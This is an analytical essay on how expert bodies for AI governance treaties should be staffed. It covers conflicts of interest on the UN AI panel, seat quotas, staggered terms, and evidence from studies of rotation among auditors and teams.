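Oweke counted four panel members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse works for Microsoft, Joëlle Barral for Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel for Meta and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce. The resolution allows this. Its limit of two members per affiliation keeps one company from dominating, but it doesn't limit the total number of members who work for companies, so ten firms could have filled half the seats.

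In June, EEAS's *EU Statement* (2026) asked how the panel handles conflicts of interest in practice, since many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. Ressa answered that members update their disclosures continually, that confidentiality rules apply, and that the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. She said members raise any concern about undue influence openly within the panel. She added that companies and governments will naturally take a close interest in the panel but may not interfere with its work.

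Outsiders have to take much of this answer on trust. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, looked for the individual declarations in the report and found none. The report lists its funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation built on technology wealth, but gives no amounts or conditions. They stress that none of this is evidence of capture. Their own article is a fair example of the disclosure they want. Notes beneath it state that Dignum sat on the UN body that proposed the panel and that the publisher has taken money from the Omidyar Network.

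In September the argument widened from employers to donors. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The resolution assumes that members will have interests and requires them to declare them, so the UN admitted less than it may seem. A funding tie is also harder to interpret than a salary, since one donor may support both an AI company and its critics. But the story appeared four days after the panel published a brief on an OpenAI incident, and readers had no public register of these connections.

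Barral's case shows why a register would help. The day after that brief came out, she warned that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Many scientists with no stake in the industry would agree with her, but her employer sells AI, and nobody outside the panel can tell whether her job influenced her view. That doubt hurts the panel even if it is unfair to her.

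A simple remedy would be to exclude anyone with such ties. The European Union (2025) took this approach for the scientific panel of up to 60 experts that supports its AI Act. Under its rules, members should be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models.

Most people who have trained and tested the latest models did so at the companies that make them, and many academics in the field depend on those companies for grants or computing power. A panel with none of these people would have fewer conflicts of interest but would work from older information.

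Yet the UN panel's conflicts of interest haven't brought it much inside knowledge. No member lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. Barral works for the maker of Gemini, but her listed responsibilities there are research and healthcare. Working for an AI company doesn't guarantee experience with the systems a treaty would regulate, and an employee bound by confidentiality may not be able to share the most useful facts.

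Excluding company staff also wouldn't remove company influence from the evidence. Tucker and colleagues observe that the preliminary report warns about developers assessing their own products, but then relies on those developers' evidence for its claims about capabilities. Independent members would face the same problem unless they had another source of evidence, such as outside evaluators with access to the models.

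There are several options for handling conflicts of interest between disclosure and exclusion. Tucker and colleagues report that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database, while the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, keeps them confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues recommend publication, a similar committee, and recusal rules, under which members step aside from decisions that touch their interests. For a treaty body, recusal seems the most important. A Google employee could explain to colleagues how a safety test works, then leave the room while they decided whether Google's models had to pass it.

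### Filling twenty seats

Quotas by region and quotas by field can each look reasonable but be impossible to meet together. For example, a treaty body with 20 seats might reserve four for each of five regions and five for each of four fields: model testing, cybersecurity, biology and law. If all the qualified model testers and cybersecurity specialists came from two of the regions, an exaggeration that keeps the arithmetic simple, those regions would have to fill ten seats but would have only eight.

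Those two fields need ten seats, but the two regions have only eight, so the body is two specialists short no matter how many qualified candidates the regions have. It has at least three ways to fix this.

| Change to the rules | Seats for the two regions | Seats for the other three | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep both quotas and lower the standard for two seats | 8 | 12 | Two members don't know their field well enough |
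| Let each region hold three to five seats | 10 | 10 | Regions no longer have equal shares |
| Guarantee each field four seats and leave four open | 8 | 12 | Two fewer testers and cybersecurity specialists |

The second option looks best to me-too negotiators and scientists alike only if every region accepts a small difference in seats.

 Flexible ranges cost a region one seat at most, whereas a weak specialist may cost the body a correct threshold.

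The last two options also have a side effect that the totals don't show. Every model tester and cybersecurity specialist would come from two regions, and every biologist and lawyer from the other three. When the body discussed a limit on computing power, the latter three regions would have members present but none able to check the argument. Deputies or trainees from those regions could sit with the technical members and prepare to take over later.

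A ban on company ties makes the shortage worse. Suppose 12 qualified model testers are willing to serve, but eight work for AI developers or depend on their funding. The ban leaves only four candidates for the five seats. The body can leave a seat empty, recruit someone who has recently left a company, or admit one company expert under a recusal rule.

The UN resolution avoids this arithmetic by calling for "balance" instead of fixed quotas. This made it easier for the Secretary-General to find a workable list, but it also meant that critics had no clear standard to check the list against.

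### The Oxford proposal: separate the states from the experts

Writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative before the UN settled its design, Morse and colleagues proposed separate bodies for governments and scientists. The General Assembly would elect a council of 40 states for three-year terms, with three or four seats reserved for each region and the rest open. By custom, the leading AI countries would always have seats. The council would approve an expert committee of 15 to 20 people from a list the UN drew up.

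Members of that committee could not work in industry or government or earn significant income from either, though former employees could serve. The committee would appoint four working groups of 15 to 20 outside experts each, on capabilities and risks, impacts, access to AI, and sustainable development. Up to three people in each group could have industry ties.

That makes as many as 12 industry-tied experts among the 60 to 80 in the working groups, or 15 to 20%. Four of the UN panel's members, or 10%, work for large US technology firms. So the Oxford design could include more company experts than the UN did, but it would keep them off the committee that drafts the main report. This is a sensible answer to the dilemma because it uses what these experts know without letting them make the final decisions.

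The council of states is the riskier part. It would approve the annual report and could change the wording with a two-thirds majority (27 of 40 votes). A state that lost could add a footnote of dissent. Ireland's representative used a footnote in the UK-commissioned interim report to record a concern that the tone was too negative, and the report still went ahead. Amendments are more dangerous because 27 governments could soften a finding that every expert supported. Morse and colleagues accept this risk because governments are more likely to use a report they have approved. For a treaty, letting states publicly reject or ignore the experts' advice would be safer than letting them rewrite it.

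### The Carnegie proposal: two assessments

Pouget and colleagues, in their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, doubted that any single body could do the whole assessment. Including more countries brings political support but slows the work, and relying on peer-reviewed research makes a report rigorous but leaves out the newest company data. They therefore proposed two assessments. One would be the UN's, a broad report that governments would help shape over several years, much as they do at the IPCC, where government representatives approve the summary line by line. The other would be a yearly report by independent scientists, covering only the risks of advanced AI and hosted by a body such as the OECD or the network of national AI safety institutes.

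The UN then set up a panel led by scientists that reports every year on a broad range of subjects, without governments approving the text. This is close to what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They had warned that such a body might dilute its work on risks and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving states. The results so far are mixed. The panel's first brief was about loss of control, so it has not neglected risk. But India told the Assembly in June that the panel should give equal attention to AI's benefits, and the United States rejects the panel altogether.

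In a way, there are already two assessments, because the report that the UK commissioned has continued alongside the UN panel. Ressa said the panel had drawn on the report. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the two processes share some experts so that each could learn from the other. But Bengio has chaired the report and co-chairs the panel. A treaty that relied on two assessments to check each other would need different people to lead them.

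## How rotation works: terms, staggering and turnover

Frequent rotation keeps a body's knowledge current but weakens its institutional memory. Drafters can adjust this trade-off through term lengths, renewal rules and the dates on which terms end.

### Fixed terms: the chemical weapons board

The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board is the permanent board behind the temporary group on AI. Its terms of reference, contained in the OPCW decision *Scientific Advisory Board* (2004), limit each of its 25 members to two consecutive three-year terms. If a member leaves early, the Director-General appoints a replacement for only the rest of that term, so the seat still comes free on its original date.

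A member can therefore serve at most six years in a row. The wording doesn't stop former members from returning after a break, which could help in a field with few specialists.

The terms of reference do not stagger members' end dates, but the membership has still changed gradually. The OPCW (2022) announced six new members that March. Five more joined in January 2024 and four were due to leave that December, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024). Four newcomers arrived in January 2025, and the OPCW expected seven members, more than a quarter of the board, to leave at the end of that year. No rule prevents a larger group from leaving together.

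### Staggered terms: the pollutants committee

The Stockholm Convention restricts persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down very slowly in the environment. Its Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee assesses chemicals that governments want to add to the treaty's annexes and advises the parties on whether to list them. The committee is a closer model for an AI body than most because it reviews the treaty's rules.

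The Stockholm Convention's *Establishment of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* gives the committee 31 seats: eight for Africa, eight for Asia and the Pacific, seven for the Western group, five for Latin America and the Caribbean, and three for Central and Eastern Europe. The conference of the parties decides which countries fill vacant seats, and each of those governments designates an expert. Members serve four-year terms, with at most two in a row.

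To keep the first members from all leaving at once, the parties gave about half of each region's members a two-year term and the rest a four-year term. Where a region had an odd number of seats, the smaller group got the two-year terms. This gave 14 members two years and 17 members four, so either 14 or 17 seats come up for appointment every two years. The pattern still held about a decade later, when the Stockholm Convention's *Operation of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* appointed 17 experts and listed 14 countries to nominate members for terms starting in May 2016.

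Splitting the terms within each region was a good idea. If all eight African members had received short terms, Africa could have lost all its experienced members on one day, even though the committee as a whole kept more than half of its experienced members.

When countries share seats, each can wait much longer for a turn than the term lengths suggest. The decision lists 53 countries in the African group, which has eight seats. If all of them took part and the seats rotated evenly in single four-year terms, each country would get a turn about every 26 years. The Western group has 29 countries for its seven seats, so a full cycle would take more than 16 years. Under an AI treaty with the same arrangement, the United States would have an expert on the body for four years and then none for more than twelve. Neither the United States nor anyone who wanted well-informed thresholds should accept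 that. A treaty could guarantee each of the leading AI countries a seat and rotate only the people who fill it.

The committee can also bring in expertise without waiting for a seat to open up. It may invite up to 30 outside experts, normally from a roster, and can look elsewhere if nobody on the roster knows the subject. An AI body could use the same power to hear from someone who had tested a model released last month.

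### A new team for each review: the climate convention

Countries in the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) report on their greenhouse gas emissions and climate policies, and teams of experts check the reports. These teams review compliance, but a treaty could staff reviews of its own rules in the same way.

The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twentieth session* (2015) contains the rules for reviewing the convention's mostly industrialised "Annex I" countries. For each review, the secretariat assembles a team from a roster of experts, most of them nominated by governments. Together, the members must have all the skills the review needs. Each team has two lead reviewers, one from an Annex I country and one from outside that group.

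No expert may be a national of the country under review, or have been nominated or funded by it. A team with "identical composition" also can't review the same country twice in a row. Read literally, that is a weak requirement, because changing one member would satisfy it.

The 2018 rules for reviews under the Paris Agreement keep most of this design. The UNFCCC made training compulsory for experts before they join a team, and asked the secretariat to make every effort to choose lead reviewers who have taken part in earlier reviews. The section on team composition does not repeat the nationality rule, though the secretariat could still follow it.

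That rule would work badly for an AI treaty's rule reviews. A climate team usually has an obvious country to exclude, whereas a lower computing threshold would affect American and Chinese companies most. Excluding experts from both countries would remove many of the people who best understand the threshold. Asking members to step aside from particular decisions would do less damage.

The main advantage of a roster is that the secretariat can choose experts after it knows the question. If AI agents started cooperating in ways nobody expected, the secretariat could look for researchers who had studied such cooperation. A standing body would have to rely on members appointed two years earlier, perhaps for their knowledge of chatbots.

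But a roster needs many experts. By 30 September 2025, the Paris reviews had involved 335 expert participations in more than forty teams, or between seven and eight people per team, according to the UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* (2025). CoPACB (2019), a coalition for capacity-building under the Paris Agreement, had already recommended adding experts who were active, available and financially supported. Lead reviewers have since warned of a pressing need to attract and train more people, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Experts gear up for new wave of climate reports under Paris Agreement*.

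A long roster can therefore be a poor guide to who will turn up. An AI roster would also go out of date quickly, because someone who was testing new models when their government nominated them may since have moved into management. Each entry should probably expire, perhaps 18 months after the person's last hands-on work.

### How turnover determines length of service

For a body with a constant number of seats and a steady intake, the arithmetic is simple:

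average service in years = number of seats ÷ new members per year

A body with 27 seats needs 27 person-years of service every year. If nine people join each year, they must serve an average of three years each.

Suppose those 27 members serve three-year terms and a third of the terms end each year, so nine seats open annually. If no terms are renewed, newcomers fill all nine, and members serve an average of 27 ÷ 9 = 3 years.

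Suppose half of the first-term members get a second term and nobody gets a third. If *n* newcomers join each year, *n*/2 of the people who joined three years earlier will stay on. Together they fill the nine seats, so *n* + *n*/2 = 9 and *n* = 6. Average service rises to 27 ÷ 6 = 4.5 years, as expected when half of the newcomers serve three years and half serve six.

The OPCW's board seems to work in much this way. It gained six members in 2022, five in 2024 and four in 2025, and would have gained seven in 2026 if it filled every vacancy. An average of 5.5 new members a year for 25 seats implies about four and a half years of service. Since the board's rules set three-year terms, roughly half of its members probably get a second term. The estimate leaves out 2023 and assumes a steady intake, but it shows how much renewals can lengthen average service beyond the official term.

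### What staggering does to current knowledge

Turnover figures don't measure how much members still know about the latest models. We can estimate this by assuming every expert arrives with a frontier knowledge score of 1, stops practising on appointment, and loses half of what remains each year. The rate is invented for illustration, and may be about right for someone who tests AI models but is surely too fast for a treaty lawyer.

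If all 27 members start together, the body's average knowledge is 1 in the first year, 0.5 in the second and 0.25 in the third. Then the whole membership changes and the cycle repeats. In a staggered body, just after each yearly change, nine members are new, nine have served one year and nine have served two, so the average is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 3, or about 0.58.

The body that changes all at once also averages 0.58 over three years, so staggering adds no knowledge overall. It removes the low point but also the high point, which is worthwhile for an AI treaty because nobody can choose the year in which a dangerous new capability appears. A staggered body also always has nine people fresh from practice who can correct the others, while the body that changes all at once has none in its second and third years.

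| Design for 27 seats | New members a year | Average service | Members who also served the year before | Knowledge just after each yearly change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year terms that end together | 27 every third year | 3 years | None in a year of change, otherwise 27 | 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 |
| Staggered three-year terms | 9 | 3 years | 18 | 0.58 |
| Staggered three-year terms, half renewed once | 6 | 4.5 years | 21 | 0.41 |
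| Staggered two-year terms | 13 or 14 | 2 years | 13 or 14 | About 0.75 |
| Staggered three-year terms, members keep practising | 9 | 3 years | 18 | 0.77 |

Renewals leave the task force with less recent practical experience. When half of the members get a second term, nine of the 27 seats belong to people who left practice at least three years ago, and the average drops to 0.41. But renewals also raise the number of members who can remember the previous year's decisions from 18 to 21.

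Under these assumptions, only shorter terms or continued work in the field can raise the average above 0.58. In the table's last row, members who keep working in the field are assumed to lose a quarter of their frontier knowledge each year instead of half. This raises the average slightly more than cutting terms to two years does, and the body keeps more of its experienced members.

Letting members keep working in the field looks like the better option, but it makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Requiring them to leave AI companies protects their independence, but their knowledge starts to go out of date once they leave. Part-time appointments with recusal would keep their knowledge current, as would recruiting from outside evaluators with access to the models.

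Term lengths can vary by field. A body could give model testers two-year terms and lawyers four-year terms, since the law of treaties changes more slowly than AI agents do.

### What keeps the memory

Even a staggered body eventually loses everyone who took part in a given decision. With three-year terms and no renewals, this takes three years, and a threshold the body sets may stay in force longer than that.

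Permanent staff can preserve knowledge from one group of experts to the next. The UNFCCC rules require the secretariat to keep a record of communications between review teams and the countries they examine. They also call for a tool that stores past questions, findings and answers, so that a new team can see what earlier teams asked. Parties to the Stockholm Convention have asked their secretariat to help incoming committee members take part effectively, if resources allow. But staff who stay for fifteen years and control the files may come to lead the experts, who stay for three. Giving every member direct access to the records would reduce this risk.

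Chairs can also provide continuity if their service overlaps. Under the OPCW's *Terms of Reference of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011), the board elects a chair and a vice-chair every year. Imee Su Martinez was vice-chair at the May 2024 session and chaired the April 2025 session. Her vice-chair, Elisa Souza Orth, had joined the board in 2022. No rule makes the vice-chair the next chair, but an AI treaty could easily include such a rule.

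Continuity is harder to maintain under the climate convention because a new team forms for every review. The lead reviewers are responsible for continuity and must ensure that the team gives priority to issues from earlier reports.

Other treaties keep good chairs for a long time. Peter Dawson led the pollutants committee for six years, according to the BRS Conventions' *Six years at the helm*. The Montreal Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises on substitutes for ozone-depleting substances. The parties gave two of its co-chairs, Marta Pizano and Ashley Woodcock, four more years each in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Membership of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*. They gave both another four years in a later decision, published on the Secretariat's website.

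Long service of this kind would be riskier in AI. Under the assumption above, a chair who had stopped practising eight years ago would retain less than 1% of their frontier knowledge, though they could still explain why the body had rejected a proposal. A sensible arrangement might pair a veteran with a co-chair who had recently worked on the newest models.

Written methods last longest, provided someone updates them. In May 2026, 87 lead reviewers met in Bonn and online and agreed on guidance for eight issues that had come up in recent Paris Agreement reviews, according to the UNFCCC's *Lead reviewers strengthen guidance for transparency report reviews* (2026). One issue was that teams judged countries' progress on their climate plans in different ways. The guidance lets newcomers apply what earlier teams learned without having met them. However, only 63 of the 83 experts invited to the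 previous year's meeting took part, according to the UNFCCC (2025).

The pollutants committee must give reasons for each recommendation to list a chemical, along with any dissenting views and the supporting documents. An AI body should do at least as much. It could record which models each threshold was meant to cover, which tests the threshold was based on, and what evidence would show that it had stopped working. New members could then tell whether an old argument still held, instead of repeating it or taking it on trust.

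### The UN panel's single end date

Terms on the UN AI Panel are fixed and not staggered, and all 40 end on 11 February 2029, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The UN General Assembly resolution neither allows nor forbids a second term.

If all the members had stopped practising on appointment, the assumption above would put their frontier knowledge at 0.25 by February 2028, a year before their terms end. Most have kept their jobs in research or industry, so the real loss should be smaller. But all the institutional memory could be lost, because all 40 members, including the co-chairs, finish on the same day. The resolution also provides for secretariat support only "within existing resources and mandates", which is weak support for preserving three years of work.

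An entirely new panel would also have little time to write its first report. The panel presents its yearly report at the Global Dialogue, which alternates between Geneva and New York. The 2027 meeting will be in New York, with the report due in May, and the 2029 meeting should be there too. If the 2029 report is also due in May, the new panel would have about three months to write it, while the current members needed almost five for a preliminary report.

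Members of the Paris Agreement's compliance committee stay in office until the parties elect their successors, under rules reproduced by the Gender Climate Tracker. The UN resolution has no such clause, so if the Assembly appointed new members late, all 40 seats on the panel would be empty.

The Assembly could fix this by keeping some of the current members a little longer. It might extend 13 of them by one year and 13 by two, and fill the other 14 seats with new people for full three-year terms. From then on, 13 or 14 seats would come up every year. The pollutants committee's practice of splitting terms within each region would work here almost exactly:

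| Regional group | Current seats | Extended to 2030 | Extended to 2031 | Replaced in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and allied countries | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 10 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Africa | 8 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 | 13 | 13 | 14 |

Alternatively, the Assembly could appoint 40 new people in 2029 and give them terms of one, two and three years. This would be simpler and would not reward current members, but it would lose the first panel's experience to preserve that of later panels.

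If the Assembly extends some terms, it should draw lots within each region to decide which members stay. Otherwise, members hoping to stay would have a reason to avoid offending governments during their last year. Drawing lots could upset the balance of fields and genders, but the Secretary-General could correct this through the 14 new appointments.

The resolution allows the Assembly to reconsider the panel's terms of reference during a review at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. That would be a natural time to introduce staggered terms. The UN made the first appointments five and a half months after the founding resolution, so a decision at the end of that session, in September 2028, would probably come too late to avoid a gap.

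## What studies of rotation in other settings found

No published study seems to have tested whether rotating the members of a treaty's expert body improves its decisions. The evidence is indirect and comes from studies of students playing bribery games, pollution auditors in India, factory inspectors, company accountants and small groups solving problems in laboratories.

### Bribery games

In 1998 the German federal government issued a directive to rotate officials in posts at risk of corruption. The reasoning was that a firm pays a bribe first and has to trust the official to return the favour, which is more likely if the two expect to meet again. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink 1999) tested this with students at the University of Bonn.

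Each student played either a firm or a public official for 30 rounds, with instructions that never mentioned bribery. The firm could offer a bribe of one to nine points, for a fee of two points, and an official who accepted received three times the bribe. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave each of them 36 points, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30. A corrupt decision also took three points from each of the 16 other players. Every accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings.

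Abbink's 54 players changed partners at random every round, while the 18 pairs in an earlier experiment with the same game had stayed together throughout. The average offer was 1.65 points with rotation and 2.93 in the fixed pairs, and officials made the corrupt decision in 14.3% of rounds instead of 43.3%. But officials turned down bribes about as often as in the fixed pairs. Rotation reduced corrupt decisions partly by letting officials take the money and give nothing in return. Abbink published the work in a journal in 2004 as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*, with the same conclusion.

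Later experiments agree more about how rotation affects officials than about how it affects firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer corrupt decisions. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that officials in both countries were less likely to return the favour when a stranger bribed them. Bühren also found that the German players in the role of firms expected this and offered bribes less often.

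This is good evidence that rotation can weaken a corrupt relationship, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effect in a real institution, because no ministry could change every official's contacts as often as Abbink did. As Abbink points out, the game also leaves out the drawbacks of rotation, including the need for training and the loss of people who know the work. Those drawbacks are the main objection to rotating the members of expert bodies.

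### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year since 1996. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had independent engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. For soot and dust from boilers, the auditors had reported that 93% of factories were within the legal limit, but the engineers found that 59% were above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a factory to be within the limit.

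The rules already included rotation, at least on paper. An audit firm could inspect the same factory for no more than three years in a row. This didn't keep the auditors honest, probably because the factory also chose its next auditor, and a firm known for leniency could expect work elsewhere.

Duflo and colleagues then changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. They randomly assigned each factory an auditor and paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Factories in the old system paid about 24,000 rupees, less than the cost of a proper audit. Engineers rechecked a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year, the more accurate auditors also earned a bonus.

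The share of readings that were false passes fell from 29% to around 5%. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), with most of the drop coming from the dirtiest plants.

Random assignment may not explain all of this improvement, because every factory in the reformed system got the whole package and the sample was too small to test each part separately. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better people. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had an effect of their own, although something else could have changed at the same time.

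Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. An auditor assigned by lot but paid too little would still skip the measurements. Rechecks would achieve little if a lenient auditor could count on being rehired. For treaties, I think changing the reviewer does little good if the party under review picks the replacement.

### Fresh eyes in factories and company accounts

Honest reviewers can also miss things because they have seen them before. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large company carried out the audits for brands that wanted to know whether their suppliers used child labour, blocked fire exits or underpaid workers.

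Audit teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and adjusted for the tendency of factories to improve from one audit to the next. But they did not assign auditors at random, and nobody knows how many violations each factory really had. A returning auditor may have overlooked problems or judged that some weren't worth reporting.

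The comparison is between teams with at least one returning member and teams with none. This is awkward for staggered terms, because a treaty body that keeps two thirds of its members each year would always be in the first group.

Who paid for the audit mattered more than familiarity. Audits yielded 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid instead of the brand. Teams also reported more violations when their longest-serving member had been at the company longer, though each extra year added less. By these estimates, a team whose longest-serving member had three years at the company would report roughly 7% fewer violations than one whose longest-serving member had five. A new team could therefore easily do worse than a familiar one if its members were also less experienced. Training helped too, and each extra course taken by the best-trained member was associated with about 0.14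 more reported violations. Short and colleagues recommend rotating auditors, and their results support training them at least as strongly.

Financial auditing should offer the best evidence, because many countries require companies to change the firm that checks their accounts, the partner who leads the work, or both. *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation* (Florio, 2024) covers 128 studies published from 2000 to 2022. Of these, 43 were in favour of mandatory rotation, 41 were against it, 33 were neutral and 11 were mixed.

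This near tie is weaker evidence than it seems. Counting studies gives a small survey the same weight as a large analysis of company accounts. Of the 80 studies that looked only at changes of firm, 52 came from countries that had never required them. Many researchers there instead studied how long an auditor had worked with a client. But a company that keeps its auditor for twenty years by choice may differ in other ways from one that is legally required to switch. Florio reasonably concludes that one rule won't suit every country, but this also means that treaty drafters can't rely on the literature to decide what to do.

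A newer study, *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (Federsel, 2024), looks more directly at whether rotation brings a fresh perspective. Auditors in Europe must list the "key audit matters" of each audit, which are the topics that needed the most attention. The study compared these lists from year to year for 1,542 companies in 29 European countries.

| Change since the previous year | Company-years | Topics listed | New topics | Topics dropped | Average share of topics that were new |
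|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,459 | 2.47 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 19% |
| New partner, same firm | 1,089 | 2.50 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 22% |
| New firm | 555 | 2.59 | 1.03 | 1.12 | 37% |

A new partner barely changed the list, but a new firm changed it a lot. Federsel suggests that a new partner inherits the firm's standard methods and much of the old team. New members of a treaty task force may likewise produce much the same report if they work with the same staff, templates and tests.

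New firms also dropped about half a topic more than usual, so the total hardly grew. Some of the dropped topics may have been stale, but others may still have mattered, so the new list wasn't necessarily better. Horton and colleagues (2021), whom Federsel cites, found in Italy that changing the audit partner improved audit quality but changing the firm did not.

### New ideas and lost memory

Expert bodies also have to think of threats that nobody has listed yet. In *Old wine in a new bottle*, Choi and Thompson (2005) ran two experiments on whether new members help with this kind of task. They moved randomly chosen people between some groups during a series of creative tasks and kept the other groups the same. The groups with changing members produced more ideas, and more kinds of ideas.

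Newcomers who had been productive on an earlier task helped most, and they also made the existing members more creative. This suggests that a weak newcomer brings much less benefit, so selection matters. According to a digest in The Psychologist, the researchers cautioned that changing a real team can cause conflict and that creativity isn't always the goal.

In these studies, a team's comfort seems to be a poor guide to its performance. Jarrett (2007), in *Mixing your teams up is key to group creativity*, describes an experiment by Charlan Nemeth and Margaret Ormiston in which people found stable teams friendlier, but teams with changed membership did better at generating ideas. Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 groups of three to five people and found that groups that received a temporary "guest" performed better, as did groups with spontaneous changes such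 as absences. An absence brings no new knowledge, so some of the benefit may come from breaking a routine.

The loss from rotation is harder to see. People who work together learn who knows what, so they can send each question to the right person. Psychologists call this shared knowledge a transactive memory system. When someone leaves, the group loses that person's knowledge and some of its understanding of what everyone else knows.

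Argote, Aven and Kush (2018), in *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, studied turnover in 109 groups of four people, each of which had to build a small computer program. In some groups everyone could message everyone else, while in others all messages went through one person. After half an hour of practice, the researchers replaced one randomly chosen member in some of the groups. They then counted the errors in each group's program and the useful ideas for improving it.

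Where everyone could talk to everyone, groups that had a member replaced made about 0.7 more errors and had 1.3 fewer ideas than stable groups. Where messages went through one person, groups that had a member replaced made about 1.6 fewer errors and had 1.4 more ideas than stable groups. These differences are large, since the average group made two errors and had a little over four ideas. Some of the individual differences could be due to chance, but the contrast between the two kinds of group is a firmer finding. Groups with a central person sent more messages to the newcomer, who had a clear role to fill.

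Argote and colleagues also cite two older studies with contrasting results. Wells and Pelz (1966) found that turnover improved the performance of groups of scientists, the people in this research most similar to treaty experts. But Lewis and colleagues (2007) found that groups with one replaced member did worse than both stable groups and entirely new ones. The remaining members tended to ignore what the newcomer offered and expected the newcomer to fill the old member's role. Staggered terms also replace only some members at a time, although replacing nine people out of 27 may feel different from replacing one member of a small group.

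### What carries over to treaty experts

The lesson from Gujarat is probably the most applicable to treaties. Treaty experts don't work for a single client, but many need a government to nominate them, and some need to be nominated again for a second term. A treaty could let someone other than that government make the final choice, and pay experts from its own budget. It could also copy the rechecks. If an AI body based a threshold on tests of twenty models, a second laboratory could repeat the tests on four of them, chosen at random. Rechecks would work for measurements but not for judgements of how much risk is acceptable, because those have no correct answer to check against.

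The bribery results apply less well to treaty committees. In Abbink's game, one official decides alone and in secret. A treaty committee usually has to persuade many members and publish its reasons, so buying one vote achieves less. Publicity has a drawback, however, because a government can see whether the report favored its position and may learn how its expert argued.

More importantly, an expert who joins a treaty body for three years keeps the same home government, and often the same employer, before, during and after the term, so rotation does not end those relationships. In the game's terms, the pair stays fixed. A short term may even make things worse, because the expert will soon need another job. The disputes over conflicts of interest on the UN AI Panel concern ties of this kind, and replacing all 40 members would not remove the conflicts if the new members had similar ties. Rotation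 should help more against a company that spends years trying to win over the committee, since it would have to start again with each new group.

The benefit of a fresh perspective seems likely to carry over, at least in part, because an AI body would return to the same thresholds every year and could keep asking the same questions. The factory study suggests a small gain, but it may understate the benefit for AI. The tricks that factories use to hide child labour change slowly, so an auditor with ten years' experience still knows most of them. An AI tester's knowledge goes out of date far sooner. New members of an AI body would therefore also bring newer knowledge, a benefit that the studies of auditors mostly did not measure.

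Laboratory studies almost certainly understate the drawbacks of rotation. Each newcomer in the programming experiment received the same short training and the same specialist information as the person who had left. Nobody could give a new treaty expert equivalent preparation, which would have to cover the treaty's history, its procedures, and the compromises the states had already rejected. The chemical weapons organisation's AI group met in full for only nine days, so a newcomer who needed one three-day meeting to catch up would have lost a third of that time.

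The finding about central members may be useful here. Giving a chair or secretary the explicit job of bringing in newcomers would take few resources. But I'd be wary of having everything go through that person, because one bad intermediary could do far more harm to a committee of 25 than to a group of four students.

The experiments on generating ideas apply to only part of a task force's work. Listing new ways AI agents could cause harm is a creative task, so changing the membership should help. But agreeing on a number that states will accept requires trust and a memory of past bargains. This is a reason to bring in guests for the first task and keep a more stable group for the second.

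### What a direct test would look like

The Stockholm Convention's pollutants committee would be a good place to start studying rotation. Either 14 or 17 of its 31 seats come up for appointment every two years, on dates fixed in advance, so no government can time the change to suit a particular chemical. Researchers could compare the last meeting before each change with the first one after it, counting the proposals the committee advanced, its requests for more data, and the members who dissented.

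The small sample is a weakness. Membership changes every two years, so twenty years include only ten changes, and some members stay for a second term. The committees also reviewed different chemicals. If governments proposed the clearest cases first, later committees would look slower and more divided even if rotation had no effect.

Climate reviews offer more cases, because the UN climate secretariat forms a new team each time. It could decide by lot whether a team includes someone who has reviewed the same country before, then compare the number of issues the teams raise. Even this would struggle to find an effect as small as the one in factories. A common rule of thumb for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference is:

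reviews needed in each group = 16 × variance ÷ difference²

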